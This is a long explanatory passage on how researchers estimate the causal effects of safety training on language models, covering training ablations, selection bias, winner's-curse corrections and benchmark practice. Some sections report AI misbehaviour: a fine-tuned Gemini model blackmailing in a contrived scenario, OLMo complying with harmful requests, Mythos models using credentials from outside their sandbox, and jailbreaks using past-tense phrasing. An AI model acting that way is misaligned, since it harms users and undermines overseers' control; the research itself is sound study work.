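An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on pairs of tasks, one for safety and one for capability, in both orders. They used three tasks of each kind, with 2,261 examples per task and three seeds. In all nine pairings, the model forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task. On average, accuracy on the safety task fell by 18 percentage points after capability training, while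 accuracy on the capability task fell by 4 points after safety training. In one pairing, accuracy on a test of social bias dropped from 98% to 55% after training on school science questions.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. Ung and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on short tasks such as labelling toxic statements, while Plaut used preference training on agents' actions. Each study varied the order of training steps within a single design, so each is good evidence that order matters for its own recipe. Neither supports a general rule that safety training lasts or that it disappears.

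### Leaving a stage out of Gemini

Researchers can also leave out a stage of a commercial model's training and see what changes. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes doing this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team gave the pre-trained versions only supervised fine-tuning, using Gemini's own mix of data, whereas the released versions had also gone through later stages, including reinforcement learning.

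The team measured how often the two versions of each model made the wrong choice in an alignment dilemma, answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones and cheated on a programming task. They also gave both versions 50,000 real user prompts. The scores were similar throughout, so the team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning together. They did not extend this claim to other families of models.

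In the comments, one reader suggested that Google DeepMind might just be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the method. That reader also thought the tests might miss the behaviour that reinforcement learning affects. Another asked how much of the result came from pre-training and how much from fine-tuning, which the experiment cannot show because it did not test the pre-trained models alone. A third asked whether the team had used exactly the same data and settings as in the released models. If not, the two versions differ in more than the later stages.

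The result also depends on the order of the stages. If supervised fine-tuning has already removed most harmful answers, reinforcement learning has little left to improve, even if it would have worked well on its own. The examples for fine-tuning also often come from an earlier, fully trained model, so the new model could pick up effects of that model's reinforcement learning from its answers.

The team's follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that teacher models do pass on some behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data and varied only which models had written the answers. The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to blackmail people in a contrived scenario. The model trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from other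 models, did both much less.

They then looked for the examples responsible. When they replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, the confusion about the year largely disappeared, but deleting those prompts changed almost nothing. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The measured effect of a component can therefore depend on what replaces it, so researchers should say whether the control arm had other examples instead or just fewer examples.

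### Retraining OLMo 2 on altered data

Deleting examples worked better in another experiment. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, who published with the research company Goodfire, studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after preference training it sometimes complied if the request came with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". In an example from *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's blog version of the study, the model never complied with a plain request to spread false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request included the word limit.

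Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in the paper *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, looked for the cause among the 378,341 pairs of answers in the preference data:

1. They collected 150 prompts on which the model had refused before preference training and complied after it.
2. They fed both answers to each prompt through the earlier checkpoint and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and averaged the result over the 150 prompts.
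3. For each pair in the training data, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference pointed in the same direction as the average from step 2.

Many of the top-ranked pairs seemed to have the wrong labels, because the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. To test whether these pairs caused the fault, the researchers went back to the earlier checkpoint and repeated the preference training. In some runs they removed the top 30,000 pairs, and in others they swapped the accepted and rejected answers. They also removed or swapped 30,000 pairs at random. The original data gave harmful answers to 7.63% of test prompts, compared with:

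| Change to 30,000 pairs | Pairs chosen at random | Top-ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.67% | 2.86% |
| Accepted and rejected answers swapped | 4.96% | 1.66% |

Xiao and Aranguri report that removal cut the rate by 63% and swapping cut it by 78%, both relative to the original data. The random arms work as placebos and give a stricter comparison. Swapping random pairs lowered the rate by 2.7 percentage points, possibly because it weakened the preference training as a whole. Choosing the right pairs lowered it by another 3.3 points, to 67% below the random arm. The equivalent figure for removal is 57%.

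As a side effect, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 72.5% to 68.2% when the researchers swapped the labels of the top-ranked pairs. It fell almost as much, to 68.5%, when they swapped random pairs, so the loss seems to come from swapping so many labels, whichever pairs they belong to.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the paper's margins of error, mostly under half a point, account only for the choice of test prompts. The experiment still gives a rough idea of how much runs vary. Removing 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%. Together with the original 7.63%, these have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If that variation is mostly chance, two single runs would need to differ by roughly 3.2 points to be clearly different.

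By that standard, removing the top-ranked pairs clearly worked, but the evidence that this ranking is better than the alternatives is weaker. Ranking the pairs by how toxic a language model judged the answers to be gave 3.61%, only 0.75 points more than the new method. A ranking based on gradients, which estimate how each example changes the model, gave 3.10% with 12,000 pairs removed and 5.78% with 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become unreliable for larger sets, but one unlucky run could also explain much of the increase.

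They chose OLMo because its developer, the institute Ai2, publishes the data, checkpoints and training code. Ai2 (2026) describes later work by Goodfire, which found that preference training had again made the model, this time Olmo 3, more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when they came as part of a fictional story. The researchers again traced part of the problem to training pairs whose accepted answer encouraged compliance.

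### Rewriting a stretch of training

Repeating a short stretch of training takes much less compute than repeating a whole stage. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) described a method for this and tried it on the pre-training of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They load a saved checkpoint along with the state of its optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. They then replace or edit chosen documents in the next batch of data and resume training with everything else in its original order. Because they swap documents for unrelated ones instead of deleting them, both runs get the same amount of training.

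In one test, they looked at facts that the model had first learned during a particular stretch of training, such as the capital of France. When they replaced every document that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", or the equivalent terms for the other facts, the model learned fewer of those facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. Replacing every document that mentioned either term stopped the learning completely. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so general damage to the model does not explain the result.

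They also changed the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions. Afterwards, the model relied less on stereotypes when deciding whether "she" referred to, say, a developer or a designer.

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each condition three to five times, including the one with unchanged data. Even exact repeats gave different results, which they attribute to how training is spread across many processors. So fixing the seed does not guarantee an identical run.

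The repeats with unchanged data also account for regression to the mean. In one test, the researchers picked multiple-choice questions that the model had just learned to answer correctly. When they repeated the training with the same data, the model got only 78% to 90% of them right on average. Comparing the altered runs with the original one would have counted this loss as an effect of the missing documents. Replacing the most relevant documents lowered accuracy by 13 to 42 points relative to the repeats.

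The altered stretches lasted only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, and the tests came immediately afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether the effects would last through the rest of training. Nadkarni and colleagues note that a similar method could work for other stages. A developer could use it to replace the safety examples in part of post-training and resume training from there.

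### From one recipe to safety training in general

Good experiments of this kind take a lot of computing time. Plaut's took about 400 days of processor time for models far smaller than the leading ones. Xiao and Aranguri studied only one harmful behaviour because every change to the data meant repeating the preference training. At the largest scale, even a single extra run may take more computing time than is practical, let alone three per arm.

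Researchers therefore use small models to stand in for large ones, but effects can grow or shrink with scale. The fault in OLMo 2 was worse in the 32-billion-parameter version than in the 7-billion one. In a study of documents about AI behaviour, Tice and colleagues found well-aligned answers about 75% of the time after good documents and 60% after bad ones. OpenAI later found a smaller gap on the same questions in a larger model, although that model had also gone through different training afterwards.

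How much the training can improve a model also depends on its starting score. One of the judges scored the four models in Plaut's experiment between 1.4 and 1.8 out of 3 for safety before any extra training. GPT-5 scored 2.6, so the same training would have much less room to improve it.

Even a perfectly controlled experiment measures only one safety recipe, with its own data, method and place in the sequence of training stages. Suppose the effects of different recipes have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points. A laboratory can do 20 runs with safety training and 20 without. If it uses them all on one recipe, it will measure that recipe well, but its estimate of the average effect across recipes will have a standard error of about 6.1 points. If it instead tries 20 recipes once each, every one with its own control run, the standard error falls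 to about 1.8 points, though the laboratory will learn little about any single recipe.

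## Selection that happens after training

A lottery makes two groups alike at the start, but they can differ by the time a study compares them because some people leave. Suppose the invented company with 4,000 staff draws 2,000 of them, half careful and half careless, for a course that has no effect on clicking. The course is tedious, and 400 of the careless people resign because of it before the follow-up email. The remaining 1,600 have a click rate of 12.5%, compared with 15% in the untrained group. The course appears to have cut the click rate by 2.5 percentage points, but the resignations account for the whole difference.

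*Attrition*, the loss of people from a study, biases the comparison when training affects who leaves or when different kinds of people leave each group.

Counting only the people who finish a course can cause the same problem, as with those who completed their training at UC San Diego Health. But unlike people who have resigned, people who skip a course still have an inbox, so the company can test them.

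### Lee's bounds

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, worked out how much the missing people could change a result. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 people to a safety course and 1,000 to no course. A year later, 90% of the trained group and 80% of the untrained group remain, and an inspector scores how safely each of them works, from 0 to 100. The trained employees average 70 and the untrained 66.

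Lee's method assumes *monotonicity*, which means that training affects whether people stay in only one direction. Here, the course may persuade some people to stay, but it drives nobody away. The 800 untrained people who stayed would then also have stayed if they had taken the course. The 900 trained people consist of 800 of the same kind and 100 who stayed only because of the course. Nobody can tell which 100 these are, so Lee considers the two extremes:

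1. Calculate the share of the remaining trained people who are extra: (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.9 = 11.1%, or 100 people.
2. Suppose the extra people are the worst scorers. Remove the lowest 100 scores, which average 45 in this example. The other 800 trained people average 73.1, so the effect is 73.1 − 66 = +7.1 points.
3. Suppose instead that they are the best scorers. Remove the highest 100 scores, which average 95. The rest average 66.9, so the effect is +0.9 points.

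The true effect is therefore between 0.9 and 7.1 points, before allowing for chance. This range applies only to people who would have stayed whether or not they took the course. If more untrained than trained people had stayed, the company would remove scores from the untrained group instead.

Lee developed the method for Job Corps, a US programme that gives disadvantaged young people about 1,100 hours of teaching. A lottery decided who could enrol, but only people with jobs have wages to compare. Four years later, 60.7% of those offered a place had jobs, compared with 56.6% of the others. Removing 6.8% of the wages in the first group put the programme's effect on wages between −2% and +10%. Lee considers the upper part of this range more plausible, because people who have a job only thanks to the programme probably earn relatively little.

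Monotonicity may fail even after a perfect lottery. For example, Job Corps could help some people find work and lead others to stay in education. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) reanalysed the data and found that the assumption did not hold for the whole group. Allowing the direction of the effect on employment to differ between kinds of applicants made the basic bounds much wider. The direction can also change over time. The replication in *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) assumes that Job Corps reduced employment in week 45 and raised it after week 90.

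### Heckman's correction

An older method, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, gives a single estimate instead of a range. It treats the missing outcomes as a problem of unmeasured traits. Someone who stayed although most people like them left probably has some trait that kept them there, and that trait may also affect their score. The correction has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's probability of being observed, based on whether they were trained and on their baseline characteristics.
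2. Convert that probability into λ = φ(c) / Φ(c), where Φ(c) is the probability and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The less likely someone was to be observed, the larger λ is.
3. Regress the outcome on training, the baseline characteristics and λ.

In the inspection example, λ is 0.195 for the trained group and 0.350 for the untrained group. The corrected effect is

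4 + (0.350 − 0.195) × ρσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured traits that keep people at the company and those that raise their scores. If σ is 15 points, the effect is 5.2 points when ρ is 0.5 and 2.8 points when ρ is −0.5.

The method estimates ρ from the data by assuming that the unmeasured traits follow a joint normal distribution. To be credible, it usually also needs an *exclusion restriction*, a variable that affects whether someone is observed but does not directly affect the outcome. Without one, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

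Such variables are hard to find. Lee tried the correction on Job Corps, using the number of months each person had worked in the year before the study, and estimated an effect of 1.5% with a standard error of 1.2 points. But people with more work experience may also earn higher wages, so Lee did not consider that variable, or any other in the data, credible. An employer could create a better one by randomly choosing some people to get extra reminders to attend the follow-up test. This would help with people who forget the test, but not with those who have resigned.

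### When the missing people decide the result

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI training among 388 employees of the retailer Gap. One group learned to treat Microsoft's Copilot as a "thought partner", and the other had a standard lesson on its features. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI, and a language model graded it out of 20.

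Of the 194 people in each group, 87 with the partnership training and 123 with the standard lesson submitted a document. Among those who submitted, 77.0% of the partnership group and 61.8% of the standard group got full marks, which seems to favour the partnership training. But 36 more people submitted in the standard group. If those 36 all had imperfect scores, removing them would raise the standard group's rate to 87.4%, about 10 points above the partnership group's. Removing 36 people with perfect scores instead would leave the standard group 31 points below the partnership group. Lee's bounds on the effect of the partnership training therefore run from −10 to +31 points.

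Counting everyone in the lottery reverses the result. In the partnership group, 67 of 194 people produced a perfect document (34.5%), compared with 76 of 194 in the other group (39.2%). This does not show that the training did harm either, because the partnership group worked in the afternoon, while the other group worked in the morning, and had just finished a more demanding exercise, which may have tired people.

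That earlier exercise, which employees did in pairs, shows that a result can hold despite heavy attrition. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using Copilot scored about 5 points lower out of 22 than pairs who worked as they liked. Only 71 of 97 pairs with the procedure produced a document, compared with 93 of 97 without it. The bounds on the difference ran from −7.0 to −3.3 points, so missing documents alone could not explain it.

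*Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (2022) also reports an effect that remains positive at both bounds. One programme had an estimated effect on employment of 0.113 after a year, with bounds of 0.065 to 0.114. Complete data from four months after the programme also showed a benefit.

### The best of 20 runs

Staff attrition is usually unplanned, but AI developers often choose which models to keep after seeing their test scores. A developer may train many variants, or save many checkpoints from one run, and release or report only the best.

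Suppose a developer trains 20 equally safe models, and the test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to each score. A test of about 320 prompts has roughly that much noise if the model gives harmful answers to 15% of them. The probability that all k models have noise below x standard deviations is Φ(x)^k. The average of the largest noise value is therefore

2 × ∫ x · kφ(x)Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

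For k = 20, the integral is 1.87, so the best model looks 3.7 points safer than it is. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

| Equally good models tested | Expected overstatement for the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

If the developer compared the best of 20 safety-trained models with a single model trained without the safety step, the safety training would appear to improve safety by 3.7 points even if it had no effect.

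The calculation assumes that noise is independent across models. But models that answer the same prompts tend to do unusually well or badly on the same ones, and this shared noise gives none of them an advantage. If the noise has a correlation of r between models, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are often very similar, so choosing among them usually produces less bias than choosing among separate runs.

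### Fresh tests and reused ones

Scoring the winner on new prompts removes this bias because its luck on the old prompts does not carry over. The new score is still noisy, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

This works only while the new prompts aren't used to choose the model. Suppose the developer makes 20 useless changes to a model, tests each version on the same prompts and keeps the best. The expected overstatement is again 3.7 points, and 20 more attempts raise it to 4.3. The problem can be worse if the developer reads the failures and writes training examples to fix them, because the model may then improve on those prompts but hardly at all on others.

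Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same test questions. They tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using two automatic methods of searching for better prompts. The scores reported this way averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score.

Much of that gap reflects real differences between the prompts. The reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the weights are nearly equal, since a prompt that is 5 percentage points more accurate gets only about 5% more weight. A truly better prompt would therefore beat the reference even on new questions. The researchers also picked the winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, over ten random splits. The original winners' scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than those results,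 and this difference is probably closer to the size of the winner's curse here.

Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the shortlist once tuning ends, then using one set of questions to choose among the candidates and another to score them. Their margins of error account for uncertainty in both the choice and the scores, but not for the possibility that the search could have produced a different shortlist.

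### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders usually do not know how many models a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite earlier research showing that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before releasing the best one. Their method calculates how many hidden variants a developer would need to have tested before chance could reasonably explain a published lead.

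They start from the lead divided by its standard error. For a single model chosen in advance, a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. With 27 hidden variants, the threshold is 2.68 if the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.56, and 2.31 if the correlation is 0.86. (Both figures assume a correlation of 0.5 with the competing model.) To find these thresholds, they calculate the probability that the best of k variants leads by more than m when none is truly better:

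Pr(lead > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − r))^k]

Here r is the correlation between variants, and G is the luck that affects all their leads equally. Repeating the calculation for different values of r gives a *sensitivity curve*, which shows how many variants the lead could survive at each correlation.

To see what correlations are realistic, Yang and Chen trained 20 variants of each of three open base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, varying the training data, length of training, seed and one other setting. They tested each variant on MMLU and GSM8K. The variants mostly got the same questions right and wrong. But when they averaged the two test scores, as a leaderboard would, the lowest correlation within each family was only 0.42 to 0.45. GSM8K has far fewer questions, so it contributes most of the noise in the average, and the variants agreed less on it.

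The overstatement in the best-of-20 example would be 2.8 points instead of 3.7 with a correlation of 0.45, and 1.2 points with a correlation of 0.9. The right correlation also depends on which of the benchmark's choices are treated as random. In a smaller family of five models, the typical correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's choice of subjects as random, instead of only its choice of questions.

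They then checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model was better than the next-ranked model from another provider. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be significant even without any hidden selection. The top-ranked model's lead, which had a value of 2.61, would remain significant after correcting for 27 hidden variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead with a value of 3.01 remained significant after every correction they tried in their main comparison.

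Failing this check does not show that a model is no better than its competitor, or that its developer tested any variants in secret. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers to report how many candidates they tried and to document how they fixed the list before seeing any benchmark results. The leaderboard could then publish the sensitivity curve or test the winner on independent data. Their guarantee does not cover developers who use benchmark results to create new candidates, so it would not apply to repeated tuning against a safety test.

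### Luck at the top of public leaderboards

The winner's curse can arise even if every developer submits only one model, because a leaderboard itself picks out the highest score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this effect by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of m tasks from a benchmark's N tasks and ranking the models again:

correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the drawn tasks − same model's score on all tasks)

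The square root is needed because smaller sets of tasks produce more noise. Subtracting the correction gives an adjusted score for the top position. The researchers also count how often each model comes first, second and so on in the same draws, and use these counts to group models whose order is unclear.

The comparison covered 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. Thirteen entries belonged to the leading group. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

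Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the expected overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The average error in the first-place model's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. These errors are larger than they would be on a full leaderboard because each half has fewer tasks.

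The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for variants that developers tested privately and never submitted, or for gains from tuning against the benchmark. A leaderboard would therefore also need an analysis like Yang and Chen's. Both papers study capability benchmarks, but small safety tests have the same problem.

### Why developers should still pick the safest model

Choosing the model with the best safety score is sensible because training runs that differ only in their random seed often produce models that differ in actual safety. Suppose 20 runs of the same recipe have true safety scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best-scoring model will score about 5.3 points above the average run. About half of that gap is test noise, but the other 2.6 points are real, so users get a safer model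 than they would if the developer released a run at random.

A fresh test would give a fair score for that model. But the score would still be 2.6 points higher than the recipe produces on average. If the developer compared it with a single run without the safety step, those 2.6 points would look like a benefit of the training, although they came from choosing among 20 runs.

To measure the effect of the training method, the developer should compare the average of all 20 runs with the average of several runs that lack the safety step. To measure the effect of the whole procedure of training 20 models and releasing the best, it should train 20 control models without the safety step, pick the best in the same way, and test both winners on fresh prompts.

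## How far AI evaluation uses these methods

In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues criticize much AI research for studying models only after training. Tests of trained models can show that one behaves more safely than another, but not which part of their training caused the difference.

Frauen and colleagues argue that developers underuse causal methods, even though many of their questions are causal, such as what an extra source of training text does to a model. More data does not always help answer such questions. If a language model grades the answers and favours long ones, grading more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Frauen and colleagues support their argument with examples like these and don't count how often developers use causal methods. The best figures on practice come from two reviews of benchmarks.

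### Two reviews of benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that each introduced a new benchmark for language models. The search started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and recorded how each benchmark worked.

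Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers cannot easily tell whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce. Of all the benchmark papers, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 32.4% compared models with people. A human baseline helps readers judge how good a model is, but it is not a control group for the model's training.

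These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review left out tests that companies published outside conferences. Practice may have improved since 2024.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked at safety in particular. They classified 210 safety benchmarks by the risks they cover, how they quantify those risks and how they connect scores to real harm:

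| Feature | Share of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge uncertainty in some way | 94% |
| Use fixed data | 89% |
| Test only risks that were known in advance | 81% |
| Rely mainly on pass-fail rates | 79% |
| Test single exchanges, not longer conversations | 68% |
| State which risks they cover | 34% |

Most of these benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty only with a disclaimer, so the 94% is not as much better than Bean and colleagues' 16% as it looks. Some report confidence intervals or repeat the test several times.

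Yu and colleagues recommend that researchers record the exact model version and the seeds used to sample data, generate answers and score them. This would make a measured gap between two models more reliable. A claim about the effect of training would also need several training runs.

Researchers use controls when the change they are studying is easy to make, such as adding a sentence to a prompt. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports that several studies added safety instructions to an agent's prompt and found only modest gains, with unsafe behaviour falling by 5–10%. Researchers can test the same model with and without the instructions, so they don't need matching or adjustment. Testing the effect of a training step is harder because removing the step means training the model again.

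### What developers compare

Developers often release a model with a *system card*, a document describing the model and its safety tests. Their summaries tend to compare the new model with its predecessors. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 is also more capable than those models, so the higher risk does not show that its safety training was worse.

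The card for Opus 5 also includes a more controlled comparison. Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on its consumer site, where a standing prompt includes safety instructions, than through its API without such a prompt. Both used the same model, so training cannot explain the difference.

The table lists these alongside three comparisons described earlier. They come from three developers and are not a representative sample. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind examples are research studies, not system cards.

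| Source | Versions compared | What a difference could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5 card | Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Anything that changed between the two releases |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 card | Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | Anything that changed between the two releases |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 card | Opus 5 with and without a standing prompt | The prompt, or other differences between the site and the interface |
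| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 card | Snapshots with and without harmlessness training | Safety training, if the snapshots match in other ways |
| OpenAI, study of documents about AI | One pre-trained model given good documents, bad documents or none | The documents, the extra training or chance, with one run per version |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini study | Models with and without the later training stages | All the later stages together |

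Developers can clearly make comparisons that come close to isolating a training effect. Readers have a harder time judging how a developer chose the released model. A system card could help readers allow for the winner's curse by listing the candidates, the rule for choosing among them and the chosen model's score on a fresh test.

### A fall from 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic's sandbox test, described earlier, also covered two models outside the Mythos line. The full results from Help Net Security show how much a comparison between releases can leave open:

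| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With about 1,800 scenarios per model, the margin of error on the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is roughly 1.2 points, so the two are indistinguishable. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance in which scenarios were chosen, so these two particular models do behave differently on this test.

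Which training step caused the change is a separate question, because more than the safety training differed. Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately kept some of the new model's AI research abilities at about the level of Opus 5.5 during training. The system card's account of training may not help much, since thezvi found no meaningful differences between that section and the versions in earlier cards.

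The results for Opus 5.5 count somewhat against the idea that Mythos 5.2 did better only because it recognised the test. Opus 5.5 said less often that it suspected a test, yet it had almost the same low rate of sandbox-breaking. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the two models may have reached similar rates for different reasons.

A controlled training run could reveal the cause, but testing versions that Anthropic already has would be a cheaper start. According to thezvi, the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was stronger at AI research than the released one. If the early version broke out of the sandbox far more often than the released one, the difference in their training would probably be the cause.

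### When users choose their own model

Once a model is in use, developers can collect far more data than any benchmark provides, but users often choose their own model. People who choose different models may also judge answers differently, so a difference in average ratings can reflect differences between the users as well as the quality of the models.

In an invented example, half the users are generous raters and half are strict. Generous users choose model B four times out of five, and strict users choose model A four times out of five. These are the shares of answers that users approve:

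| | Generous users | Strict users | If everyone used the model | In the usage log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Model B | 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% |

Model A is 14 points behind in the log, even though both kinds of user prefer its answers and it would be 10 points ahead if everyone used both models.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources of data to deal with this problem: the log, a small experiment and a replay of stored prompts. The method works as follows:

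1. For a small share of requests, assign the model at random and record how users rate the answers.
2. Use these ratings to estimate r(x, m), the average rating that users with prompt x would give answer m.
3. Replay stored prompts through every model in the experiment to see how each would have answered.
4. Score the replayed answers with r and average the scores for each model.

In symbols, the value of model a is

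value(a) = average over prompts x of [average of r(x, m) over the answers m that model a gives to x]

The experiment is essential because it assigns models at random instead of letting users choose them. In the log, an answer in model B's style may have high ratings partly because generous users chose B. In the experiment, people who receive that answer are no more generous than others with the same prompt, so their ratings reflect the answer's quality.

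The replay supplies the answers each model would have given to prompts that went to another model. It adds no selection if a model's answer depends only on the prompt and chance, not on unrecorded traits of the person asking. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay together are enough to recover each model's value. The log is not needed for a valid comparison, but it can reduce the error in estimating r.

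That help can matter because experiments are usually small. With 100 users per model, the experiment in the invented example would have a margin of error of about 13 points, larger than the true gap of 10. Its estimate would be correct on average but often too noisy to show which model was better.

The proof depends on several other assumptions. The replay must include everything that influenced the original answer, such as retrieved documents. The choice of model must affect ratings only through the answer. This could fail if people give higher marks to a brand they trust. The prompts in the experiment must represent those that the developer cares about. The result also covers only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user's reactions shape what the model does next, so the method does not yet apply to many of the agents whose safety worries developers most.

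Jin and Syrgkanis tested ways of using the log on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles. They measured *regret*, the average gap between the best model's score and the recommended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised ratings and 2,000 log entries, regret was 0.0170 with the experiment alone and 0.0128 with the best method that used the log. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128.

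The log on its own also scored 0.0128, so its bias did little harm in this case. That result is weak evidence about other logs, because the researchers built both the log and the experiment by resampling stored summaries, which a language model had graded. In a second test, on software fixes, the best method depended on how much weight the score gave to fixes that worked. The researchers advise developers to confirm any choice with a live randomised trial.

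A trial comparing two models would show the effect of using one instead of the other. It would show the effect of safety training only if the two models came from a controlled training run.

### Why strong designs are rare

Cost is the most obvious reason. Frauen and colleagues note that fully retraining a model for every data mixture is often infeasible, so developers rely on rules of thumb and small-scale experiments. Randomly assigning people to models is much cheaper, but it can annoy customers who wanted a particular one.

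Outside researchers would also need the base model and training data of a leading system. Developers have commercial reasons to keep these secret, and publishing a powerful model without its safety training could help people misuse it.

Some safety researchers think it is impractical to wait for a deeper understanding while companies keep deploying new models. Biderman and colleagues call this view "safety pragmatism" and accept that quick fixes are often necessary. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months, so a slow study of one version may describe a model that few people still use.

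These reasons explain why developers seldom repeat a full training run. They do much less to justify leaving out a margin of error or the number of candidate models, since reporting either takes very little work.

### The case for studying training itself

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should ask why a behaviour developed during training, as well as how to remove it afterwards. They compare current practice to film-makers leaving mistakes to fix in post-production. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. This made the pictures more varied but did not remove the model's bias.

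Safety fine-tuning is often brittle. Studies have bypassed it by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. If researchers understood how the harmful behaviour arose, they might be able to prevent it instead of hiding it.

The paper proposes three signs of progress, each harder to achieve than the last. Researchers should first be able to predict a property of a model before its training ends, then change course during training if the property is heading the wrong way, and finally design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Developers can already use a model's size and the amount of computing used to train it to forecast how well it will predict text, but they cannot yet forecast most kinds of safe behaviour.

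Researchers studying the Pythia models predicted that the models would memorise text more if it appeared later in training. Their first experiments found no effect of training order, but later work with better methods, including a difference-in-differences study by Lesci and colleagues, supported the prediction.

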